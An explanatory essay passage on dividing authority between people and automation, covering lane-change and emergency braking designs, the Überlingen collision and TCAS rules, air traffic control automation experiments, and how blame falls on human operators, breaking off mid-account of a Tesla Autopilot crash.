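P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Suppose the computer detects 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 98 per cent of approaching cars. Hard protection then prevents 88 per cent of the crashes. For a warning or soft protection, multiply that figure by the probability that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. If 80 per cent of drivers do so on hearing a warning and 90 per cent on feeling the wheel stiffen, a warning prevents 71 per cent of the crashes and soft protection 79 per cent.

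When the lane is clear, all three designs intervene falsely with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). A false warning only annoys the driver, soft protection makes the driver steer harder, and hard protection prevents the lane change. The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver wants to change lanes when a car really is approaching. A warning would then be a nuisance, but the driver might never notice that the wheel had stiffened because they would have no reason to turn it.

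Hard protection prevents the crash best in the model because the model includes only the danger in the next lane. Suppose a lorry drifts into the driver's own lane, and the driver would rather risk being hit lightly from behind than be crushed. A computer that detects the approaching car but not the lorry would keep the driver in the lorry's path. Billings had this sort of case in mind. Soft protection lets the driver override the computer by pushing hard enough, but in an emergency the driver may not have time to find out how hard that is. Drivers had this problem in the emergency-steering experiment when they fought a strong motor.

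Inagaki and two colleagues tested both cases in a driving simulator in which the computer never made a mistake. Warnings prevented fewer crashes than automatic action because some drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which blocked them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more crashes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The study may overstate how readily drivers accept automatic braking, since none of them experienced a false activation.

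Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines must be able to take authority, but that people should often be able to take it back. They propose soft protection for lane changes and think the same combination of machine action and human override could help with false braking. This is close to what Billings wanted from the MD-11, but Billings would have the person delegate first, while Inagaki and Sheridan would let the machine act first and the person object.

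### Automatic emergency braking on the road

Regulators once hesitated to let cars brake for their drivers. The international Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 required drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, writes that the Japanese authorities were cautious because they feared drivers would stop paying attention if the car always braked for them. The systems of the time tightened the seat belt, sounded a warning and then braked if the driver was late, but their designers set them to reduce the damage from a collision rather than avoid it.

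Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking as they do on adaptive cruise control. They use cruise control every day, so they can learn to trust it, and it lets them relax. Most drivers hardly ever experience emergency braking, and it takes over for only a few seconds, too short a time for them to do anything else useful. This is a good argument about those few seconds, but it doesn't cover a driver who looks at a phone for the whole journey because they think the car will probably brake if something happens.

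Evidence from ordinary traffic supports giving the car this authority. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of American cars with and without forward collision warning and automatic braking. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often than similar cars without one, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50 per cent less often. If the two systems detected danger equally well, drivers with a warning avoided only about half of the crashes that automatic braking avoided, so the 80 per cent in the example above may be too high. The comparison is rough because the two systems were not always on the same models.

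False activations occur in real traffic too. In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA upgraded an investigation of nearly three million Hondas after drivers reported that their cars had braked with nothing in the way, and that some incidents had led to crashes and injuries. Such complaints establish that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs, because the number of unreported incidents is unknown.

Automatic braking is becoming compulsory. The European Union has required it on all new cars since July 2024, but EU law also requires that the driver be able to override it, which makes it a soft protection. In the United States, NHTSA adopted a rule in April 2024 that gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit it to nearly all new cars and light trucks. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour) and to detect pedestrians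 both by day and in the dark.

The American rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. These tests can catch a common fault, but they cannot show that false braking is rare enough. A car that completed 1,000 test runs without a mistake could still have a true rate of 3 in 1,000, and the example above needed a rate closer to one in a million. Only records from very large numbers of cars in ordinary use can show a rate that low.

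### The collision over Überlingen

A disagreement in a car is usually between one driver and one machine, but the one near the German town of Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002 involved two crews, a controller and two machines. A Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and 9 crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and the controller, in Zurich, was responsible for both.

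Each aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which works independently of controllers. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. At that height it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend.

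The controller was working alone. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, his colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the radar system that night, and their work had cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres and disabled the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting paths. The controller did not know the alert was off. He was using two workstations with different radio frequencies, and for the last five minutes he was mainly occupied with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

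A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision, when his own alert went off. He and his colleagues tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not reach the responsible controller. The rules did not allow them to instruct the aircraft without consulting that controller first.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft |
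| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
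| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev crew had discussed the contradiction. After the system's first advisory, a co-pilot with no official duties on that flight said that it was an instruction to climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The navigator said that the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

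The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had called him twice. An alert sounded at his workstation 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either plan could have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, each changing height at the standard 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds, they would have ended up roughly 1,500 feet apart. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the first TCAS advisories would have worked if both crews had followed them accurately.

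### What the rules said before and after

The Tupolev crew had not broken any clear rule. Procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, but another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. European guidance advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, while the Tupolev's flight manual said the most important protection was to follow the controller and look out of the window. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its advisories. The crew had been trained to use TCAS, but never in a simulator, because theirs did not have it. The BFU counted the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the late instruction and the staffing in Zurich.

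In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey an advisory, whatever a controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. Japan had asked ICAO for the same change after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 to give advisories precedence over controllers' instructions. The exception for danger is narrow. Eurocontrol's position was that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In its final report, the BFU added that a pilot should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory.

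### What each principle would have advised

Billings's principle would have left the decision to the Tupolev's commander, as happened, but it would not have settled which advice he should follow. "The human must be in command" is also ambiguous when two people have a claim to command, and in Dekker's version the controller has to remain in command of air traffic. Giving a person's advice priority over a machine's would, if anything, have favoured the fatal choice.

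Billings could fairly reply that his principle has conditions, one of which is that each part of the system must know what the others intend. Neither the Tupolev crew nor the controller knew that TCAS had told the Boeing crew to descend. Billings also knew that people had to be able to rely on TCAS before they would obey it. In 1991 a few of its advisories had seemed so paradoxical that some people wanted to switch off the advisory function.

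According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the machine's assessment was correct and that of the person in command was wrong, with half a minute left. TCAS only gave advice, so its success depended on P(IA|warning), the chance that the pilot would act on it. Their argument would support an autopilot that flew the manoeuvre by itself, or a rule that pilots must treat the advisory as an order. Such a rule is easier to justify in the air than automatic braking is on a busy road. An unnecessary advisory usually changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet, whereas a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

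Neither principle brings out a further reason for the rule, which is that a coordinated system protects people only if nearly everyone obeys it. A pilot who overrides TCAS also makes the other crew's advisory wrong, and that crew may be following it, whereas a driver who overrides emergency braking can ruin only their own car's manoeuvre. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, as the BFU thought they should have, and it led them into the Tupolev.

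The rule that ICAO adopted gives the machine precedence but leaves the pilots in control of the aircraft, so it works like soft protection. Pilots can still refuse an advisory that would fly them into a mountain, but some will refuse for bad reasons. For such cases, engineers had already developed a change to TCAS before the accident that could reverse an advisory if the other aircraft moved the wrong way. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that it would have told the Boeing crew to climb once the Tupolev kept descending, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing crew had complied.

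The BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way for TCAS to send its advisories directly to controllers. Seven seconds after TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb, the controller in Zurich repeated his instruction to descend. A message from TCAS might have stopped him if it had reached him without waiting for his radar picture to refresh, which happened only every 12 seconds.

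## Controllers and automation in air traffic control

The rule that ICAO adopted after Überlingen covers the last half minute or so before a possible collision. Air traffic controllers normally deal with conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, many minutes earlier. At cruising height, too close usually means within 5 nautical miles (9 kilometres) horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Software can find conflicts and work out how to resolve them, so controllers and their employers have to decide how much of this work to give it, and on what terms.

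*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) describes the work at Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Two controllers staff each sector, the block of airspace they control. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has final authority in the sector. The coordinating controller makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors so that the executive controller doesn't get overloaded. When an aircraft arrives, the executive controller accepts it, tells its pilots when to climb, descend or turn, and passes it to the next sector. Letters of agreement between neighbouring centres set out, for example, how high an aircraft must be when it crosses the boundary.

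Most of this work is easier to share with a machine than driving is, partly because there is more time to respond. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so software that predicts conflicts 8 minutes ahead detects this one while they are still 128 nautical miles apart. Drivers in takeover experiments often had 7 seconds to take back control. Controllers are also professionals who already work in teams, and their employers can act when their skills fade. During the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers reported losing skill because traffic was so light, and they spent more time in the simulator to stay ready for busy days.

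Sharing is harder in one respect, though, because an aircraft can't stop and wait for help as a Waymo taxi does. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *New form of teamwork*, Michèle Rieth, a work psychologist at the University of Bremen, makes a similar comparison with trains. When automatic signalling reaches its limits, trains stand still until a person sorts out the problem. Rieth says that aircraft in the air have no such safe state, and that this is one reason why air traffic control isn't currently trying to automate the execution of decisions to the same degree.

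### Five ways to divide the authority

Designers have proposed five main arrangements, and the clearest difference between them is what happens when the controller doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | What the controller does | If the controller doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chooses and gives every instruction | Nothing happens |
| Consent | Approves or rejects the machine's plan | Nothing happens |
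| Exception | Can veto the machine's plan | The plan goes ahead |
| Separate flights | Controls some flights and leaves others to the machine | The machine goes on controlling its own flights |
| Adaptive share | Does more or less as the workload changes | It depends on the mode at that moment |

When the automation only advises, controllers stay in practice because they still make each decision. When it acts with the controller's consent, the controller does not have to compose and send the instruction. When it acts unless the controller objects, the controller has even less to do, stepping in only if something is wrong. Assigning some flights to the automation and the rest to the controller avoids having both make decisions about the same aircraft. Adjusting the automation's share of the work as traffic changes gives the controller help at busy times without leaving them idle at quiet ones.

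*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used a ten-level scale of automation. It was the work of a panel considering how far automation should go as traffic grew, set up by the National Research Council, an American body that advised the government on science. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 10, it acts without any input from the person.

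The panel set an upper limit on automation that depended on risk. It accepted computers making decisions with easily predictable results, such as handing an aircraft over to another controller. An instruction to a pilot is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may misunderstand it. For such decisions, the panel recommended that the computer do no more than suggest a preferred option. It advised that the controller then speak the instruction or enter it by hand, because this would encourage the controller to review the computer's suggestion. An "accept" button would be quicker, but the panel was willing to give up some speed for that review.

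The panel's list of human weaknesses supports its caution about exception schemes, in which a machine's plans go ahead unless the controller objects. These schemes require controllers to detect rare and unexpected events, which they do poorly. Controllers are much better at solving problems and negotiating with pilots and colleagues.

But consent also has a weakness, because nothing happens when the controller is too busy to answer a proposal. In a hypothetical example, software makes 10,000 proposals, of which one in 100 is bad. The controller catches every bad proposal they review, but is too busy to review one in 20. Under consent, the 500 unreviewed proposals are not carried out. Under exception, they all go ahead, including 5 bad ones. If each proposal would resolve a conflict, consent avoids 5 bad instructions but leaves 500 conflicts unresolved. If each only offers a shortcut that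 saves fuel, consent avoids the same 5 bad instructions and gives up only some fuel savings. Exception therefore makes most sense where doing nothing is dangerous. For conflicts, it would still be better than consent even if controllers grew complacent and reviewed only half of the proposals, because 50 bad instructions would get through, compared with 500 unresolved conflicts under consent.

The example depends on controllers being too busy to answer. The panel could reply that nobody should let that much traffic into a sector, and it warned that automation could make traffic denser and more complex while manual skills faded. It argued that safety after a failure depends on how much more time people have than they need to recover, and that designers who plan for the typical response time will reach very different conclusions from those who plan for the slowest. The National Research Council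 also recommended that designers who automate many decisions consider letting controllers adjust the degree of automation to suit their workload.

### Three times the traffic

NASA researchers tried an arrangement that went well beyond the panel's limit. They assumed that the work of keeping aircraft apart is the main constraint on how many a sector can hold. In their design, the software, not the controller, was responsible for detecting conflicts, and it resolved most of them without requiring the controller's approval.

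*Functional Allocation for Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance in NextGen* describes a February 2010 study in which six current managers certified as controllers and four retired controllers worked through scenarios of 15 and 30 minutes. In *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011) report a longer simulation from the same year, covering eight high-altitude sectors in the central United States with one controller in each. Six current managers and six recently retired controllers took turns over four afternoons. Each run involved either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft and lasted three hours, because the researchers wanted to include the boredom, fatigue and shift changes that short tests leave out.

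The software looked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. If it found a resolution that kept the delay and the changes in path and altitude within preset limits, it sent the new route straight to the aircraft by data link, a digital connection that replaces speech over the radio. Otherwise, it referred the conflict to the controller. When a loss of separation was less than three minutes away, a second program calculated a simple turn for one or both aircraft and sent it automatically when two minutes remained. Controllers also took aircraft around storms and kept arrivals on schedule.

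The busiest sector in the simulation reached 62 aircraft at once, more than three times the normal limit without such automation, which was at most 18. Prevot and colleagues found high throughput, excellent efficiency and good timekeeping. But conflicts that appeared at short notice sometimes ended with aircraft too close together, especially when aircraft were climbing or descending through complicated traffic. More aircraft flew into storm cells when heavy arrival traffic coincided with growing storms.

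The emergency turns also caused extra work. A turn usually resolved the immediate conflict but left the aircraft without a route to its destination, so the controller had to plan and send one. The researchers listed this among the things to improve and were testing revised tools on the same scenarios. They concluded that with further refinement, such automation could routinely handle traffic levels that were unachievable at the time. Their simulation assumed that every aircraft had data link, which made the traffic easier to automate than a mix of aircraft with and without it.

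A good argument for the arrangement is that a controller with two minutes left and dozens of other aircraft on the screen may be unable to resolve a conflict, whatever their authority. But for the same reason, the controller can't be the fallback if the software fails. A person who can manage 18 aircraft can't take over 62. Someone would first have to stop more aircraft from entering the sector and wait for others to leave, and at 480 knots an aircraft needs 20 minutes to cross 160 nautical miles. The extra capacity is therefore safe only if other automation can keep the aircraft apart during those minutes.

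In 2012 NASA tested a more gradual change. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes a two-week simulation in which controllers in five neighbouring sectors worked with four ways of dividing functions between themselves and the automation, each matching a more advanced stage of automation. Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues found that controllers met their safety and capacity goals, but differed in how they used the automation and how far they trusted it. The researchers regarded this flexibility as a success, but it could make shift changes harder because the incoming controller would need to learn which jobs the outgoing one had been leaving to the software.

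### Sharing a sector flight by flight

Maastricht is developing a system in which software would handle simple, routine flights from start to finish and controllers would keep the complicated ones. De Rooij contrasts this with the usual strategy of automating one function after another for all flights, which gradually turns the controller into a supervisor. Controllers who handle some flights entirely keep practising every part of the job. But all the aircraft share the same airspace, so a flight handled by a controller can come into conflict with one handled by the software, which De Rooij calls a mixed conflict.

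In his first experiment, six Maastricht controllers each handled the same 90 minutes of simulated traffic, with 104 flights in all and between 15 and 30 at a time. They could give any flight to the software or take it back at any time. The software followed simple rules that let it change only the altitude of aircraft and left every mixed conflict to the controller. Each controller also saw a different set of suggestions about which flights to delegate, but most controllers ignored them.

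The controllers delegated freely to the software, handling flights themselves for only 23 per cent of the total flight time, but they gave 51 per cent of the instructions. They would often take a flight, send it on a more direct route, which the software couldn't do, and hand it to the software within a minute. This may be why delegating more flights was not associated with a lower reported workload. The controllers strongly preferred to delegate flights that crossed the sector without changing height. Three of the six flatly rejected giving the software one sector and the controller another.

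They also stopped looking closely at the flights they had delegated, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller was surprised by an alert about a mixed conflict less than two minutes away, and explained that the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". The colour may have contributed. De Rooij used blue for the automated flights, but Maastricht's real screens show a controller's own flights in green and use blue for flights in the area that another controller is handling, so years of work had taught these controllers that somebody else was looking after the blue ones.

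A later experiment took the choice away from the controllers to find out which allocation worked better. Fourteen controllers, with 6 to 33 years of experience, each handled the same 25 minutes of busy traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg twice. About half of the flights were automated each time, and the controllers couldn't take them over.

One scheme allocated flights by traffic flow. The software got the flights that needed to change height by less than 5,000 feet, plus all those arriving at or leaving Amsterdam. The other allocated them by interaction. De Rooij simulated each flight's expected path in advance, looked for pairs likely to come within about 10 nautical miles of each other, and gave both aircraft in a pair either to the software or to the controller. Whichever had the pair could then choose which aircraft to move.

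Eight of the 14 controllers had an alert for an imminent loss of separation when flights were allocated by flow, and none did when flights were allocated by interaction. With allocation by interaction, fewer of the controllers' conflict checks were on mixed pairs. Nine controllers preferred it, and two preferred allocation by flow. The gain in efficiency was tiny, since the total distance flown hardly changed. Controllers gave an average of 41 instructions to change height, compared with 33 under allocation by flow. Their workload ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when allocation by flow happened to leave them with more flights.

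The alerts are weaker evidence for grouping flights by interaction than they seem, because they were mainly caused by a gap in the software's rules. The letters of agreement require aircraft bound for Amsterdam to be down at 25,000 feet ten miles before a certain point near the Dutch border. The software got them down only at the point itself, so they stayed high for longer and crossed the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. In real traffic, that conflict would not have arisen. Allocation by interaction gave the Amsterdam flights to the controllers, who followed the agreement without having to think about it. A programmer could add the missing rule, and much of the difference between the schemes might then disappear.

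The agreement was part of what Klein and colleagues call common ground, and controllers had relied on it for so long that they found it hard to work with software that ignored it. De Rooij concludes that the software needs the same rules as the controllers and should be able to give the same instructions. His experiments don't show how controllers would cope with a breakdown, because the software never failed.

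### One conflict between two aircraft

An example of a mixed conflict shows what observability and directability would require here. The controller is handling a westbound airliner, and the software is handling an aircraft bound for Amsterdam. Both are flying at 36,000 feet and 480 knots, and both will reach the point where their paths cross at right angles in 8 minutes. They will come within 5 nautical miles of each other after about 7.5 minutes. The Amsterdam aircraft has to descend to 25,000 feet anyway, but the software has scheduled the descent to start in 10 minutes, because staying high saves fuel.

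The radar screen shows the position and height of both aircraft. The controller can work out from this that they are in conflict, but can't tell whether the software is about to start the descent early, has failed to detect the conflict, or has detected it and left it to the controller. Each possibility calls for a different response. To make the plan observable, the display has to show that the software has detected the conflict, who is supposed to resolve it, and where on its route the Amsterdam aircraft will start and finish its descent. All six controllers in de Rooij's first experiment wanted to see where climbs and descents would start and end. In the second, the software marked mixed conflicts up to 8 minutes ahead but still didn't show its planned descents.

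NASA's prototype did better on the first two points. Its list of conflicts showed the time left before each loss of separation and used a coloured box to mark each conflict's status. White meant that the software had started working on a resolution, green that it had sent one, and yellow that it needed the controller's help. Controllers could quickly see which conflicts to leave to the software.

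Directability matters as soon as the controller disagrees with part of the plan. If the descent starts in 6 minutes instead of 10, at 2,000 feet per minute, the Amsterdam aircraft will be 3,000 feet lower by the time the two come close. That resolves the conflict without changing the rest of the software's plan. But the controllers in de Rooij's second experiment could not make a descent start earlier. They had to move their own aircraft out of the way instead, which they disliked. Several said they would have liked to "nudge" the automation.

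The NASA prototype allowed this sort of partial change. By clicking on different parts of the display, a controller could ask the software for the best resolution overall, for one that moved a particular aircraft, or for one that moved it only sideways or only up or down. The proposed route then appeared on the screen, and the controller could change it by dragging its points. The software immediately checked each version for conflicts with other traffic, and the controller could send the finished route to the aircraft with a single command.

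For a nudge to help, the software also has to keep the change. If it recalculated a minute later and moved the descent back to save fuel, the controller would have to keep watching the aircraft, which would be more work than controlling it. The software needs data about the controller's plans too, because the controller may intend to send the westbound airliner up to 38,000 feet in five minutes, which would resolve the conflict without an early descent. De Rooij's software had no such data, which is why he left mixed conflicts to the controllers.

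Pilots also need time to receive and load a new route, so NASA's planning tool placed the first turn two minutes ahead of the aircraft. The researchers considered a complete new route impractical with less than three minutes to go. Partial control is useful for most conflicts that software detects early enough, but an aircraft that unexpectedly starts to descend may leave time only for an immediate turn.

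### An assistant that adapts to workload

A European project called CODA is designing an assistant that varies how much of the controller's work it does. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe three modes. In Manual mode, the assistant monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In Proactive-Strong, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The system combines advice, consent and exception.

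The assistant chooses the mode from the amount of traffic, the controller's task load and an estimate of the controller's readiness, using current values and short-term predictions. The estimate could draw on brain activity, heartbeat, eye movements and skin conductance, which researchers use to infer fatigue, stress and vigilance. The aim is to offer help shortly before a peak rather than during it.

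CODA stays well within the limit that the American panel set in 1998. The assistant does only supporting tasks that help traffic flow smoothly, and the controller alone remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The interface shows who owns each task, what the assistant proposes and a short reason for it. In workshops, the designers asked experienced controllers which tasks they would delegate, when the mode should change, how far ahead the assistant should show its plans and how much it should explain. The designers turned the answers into design requirements.

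The panel wanted controllers to adjust the automation themselves, which researchers call adaptable automation. CODA instead uses adaptive automation, in which the machine starts the change. This saves a busy controller from having to ask for help, but it again requires the controller to predict a machine that keeps changing, and it could lead to a mode error. Ignoring a recommendation in effect rejects it in Proactive-Light but accepts it in Proactive-Strong. If the assistant switches between these modes because the controller is getting busy, the effect of not responding changes just when the controller is least likely to notice.

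CODA's designers want mode changes to be visible, predictable and easy to reverse. Limiting the assistant to supporting tasks should keep the consequences of a mistake small. Veyrié and colleagues describe the design but don't measure its effect on workload or performance, though a companion paper from 2025 reports preliminary tests with people.

### What controllers want from an automated colleague

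Svensson and Rönnberg, in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, surveyed 113 working controllers in Sweden with an average of 21 years' experience. The controllers agreed most strongly that they should be able to trust the automation and to take control from it whenever they wanted. Hardly anyone would ask for automation they couldn't trust, so the answer about trust is not very informative. Their wish to be able to take control is more revealing because they cared significantly less about being able to delegate control to the automation. They also wanted reasons for its suggestions and decisions, and were least interested in talking to it.

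Controllers favoured automation that gave them suggestions to choose from, and were much less keen on letting it decide without them or take control from them. They thought it more important for the system to have data on their workload than on their stress, which matters for a design like CODA that may measure both. Many were happy for software to carry out an action once they had accepted it, which is consent, level 5 on the 1998 scale.

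The controllers surveyed disagreed about supervising an automated system. One refused to "become a monitor over the system", but another was content to do only that. Designers can't satisfy both with one fixed arrangement, which is an argument for letting each controller choose. But the controllers were answering questions about imaginary systems, and they may change their minds when they use a real one. De Rooij's first six controllers had little trust in his software after a short training session and considerably more after working with it for 90 minutes.

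Many airports use an Arrival Manager, a program that works out the best order for aircraft to land. Rieth reports that some controllers felt disenfranchised by it, because working out the order was the part of the job they most enjoyed. They were left to check the program's sequence, which took time, and then carry it out. Surveys of trust can miss this complaint, and better explanations wouldn't help much with it. Rieth suggests that controllers could use the program when traffic is heavy and do the sequencing themselves when it is light, which would also keep them in practice. The experts she interviewed in several countries also thought that people and automation should each get the tasks that suit their strengths, and that the division should be flexible.

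The six controllers in de Rooij's first experiment were willing to share or hand over routine tasks and long-term planning, but wanted to keep short-term, tactical decisions for themselves. NASA's design instead gave the most urgent conflicts to the software, because people might be too slow. The controllers' preference makes sense at today's traffic levels, where they have a good picture of every aircraft, but it would be much harder to defend in a sector with 60.

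### Operational use and rules

Everyday practice is far behind the experiments. European planners divide automation in air traffic control into levels from 0 to 5, and de Rooij places current operations at level 0, where software gathers and analyses information but controllers make the decisions. At level 1 software would offer options, at level 2 it would propose the best one for approval, and from level 3 it would carry out its own decisions under supervision. American planners also expect more automation, with controllers in a more supervisory role.

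Maastricht is further along than most. In 2020 it began to colour the occupied heights in the menus controllers use to enter instructions. Since 2024 its controllers have had a display that shows which combinations of height and direction will stay free of conflict for the next 8 minutes, and highlights the aircraft that block the other combinations. Both tools give advice and leave the choice to the controller, so they need little directing. They are also observable, because the controller sees the constraints and not just an answer.

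The next steps would use a system called ARGOS, which is still in development. It would first work by consent, proposing plans for all flights and sending the ones the controller approved to aircraft with data link. Later it would control the simple flights by itself, and the controller could take any of them back. In the last step it would work by exception, controlling all flights and alerting the controller to any it wasn't designed to handle. That would give up the main advantage of the second step, which is that controllers still control aircraft every day.

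The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for such systems in 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on AI. According to Veyrié and colleagues' summary, people and AI cooperate or collaborate under human oversight at Level 2, and developers have to define who does which task, how the two share authority and what the system explains to its user. Level 2B covers closer collaboration, in which the AI can change its strategy and the division of tasks in real time. The system then has to keep communicating with the person so that they share a picture of the situation. These levels are separate from both the 0-to-5 scale and the SAE levels for cars. Veyrié and colleagues present CODA as an early exploration of Level 2B collaboration rather than a mature system.

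The agency's approach is close to the team-player argument, since the agency asks for both a shared picture and a clear way to intervene. Oversight may be the hardest part to achieve. In the first experiment, De Rooij's controllers had the authority to take back any flight and knew they were responsible for all of them, but they still paid less attention to the blue ones. Even if a developer documents the division of tasks perfectly, the controller may not be watching. The agency's requirements would be more convincing if developers also had to test, with working controllers and realistic traffic, how often people notice when an automated flight goes wrong.

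## Who answers for what the person and the machine do together

If de Rooij's software had let two of the blue aircraft come too close, investigators would have found a trained controller who had the authority to step in and didn't. Drivers of supervised cars are in a similar position, with less time and usually no training. Under the HAVEit engineers' consistency rule, nobody should answer for more than they had the authority and ability to influence, but courts, newspapers and the public don't always follow that rule.

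### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this mismatch after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system, even if nobody intended this.

One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that such accounts leave out the designers of the control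 room and the managers, who kept the reactor running even though they knew about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

Elish chose a few famous accidents, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The idea applies only to the extent that the person's control was limited. She opens with the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake, so some of the blame was fair. But only the driver was criminally punished, although Uber had chosen the software and assigned the driver to watch it for hours.

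### Whom the public blames

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver could do little. They recruited 250 people online and gave each person one of five short stories. In every story, a partly automated car drove well for a long time, met a situation it couldn't handle and told the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants used 100-point scales to rate the driver's awareness and ability to take over, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

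Participants put most of the responsibility on the driver. The car got about 65 points less and the manufacturer about 56 less. Participants understood that distraction impairs drivers, and rated distracted drivers 31 points less aware than attentive ones and less able to take over. But this hardly affected the blame. The study's best estimate is that a driver rated 30 points less able would get 2 points less blame, or 7 points less at the upper end of the confidence interval. No blame moved to the manufacturer, and it made no difference whether drivers had chosen to do something else or their minds had wandered.

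The study also found no clear effect of how long the driver had been distracted. This evidence is weaker, because participants thought the long distractions reduced awareness by only 4 points more than the short ones.

Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did shift blame to the car or its maker when the car had no pedals, steering wheel or other means of overriding it. Together, the results suggest that people consider whether the driver had the authority to intervene but largely ignore whether the driver had time to do so.

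### The crash on Card Sound Road

A crash in Florida led to the best-known court case on this question. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving near his home in Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 (100 kilometres per hour). The car displayed a message that its cruise control wouldn't brake while he pressed the accelerator, and it kept steering. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

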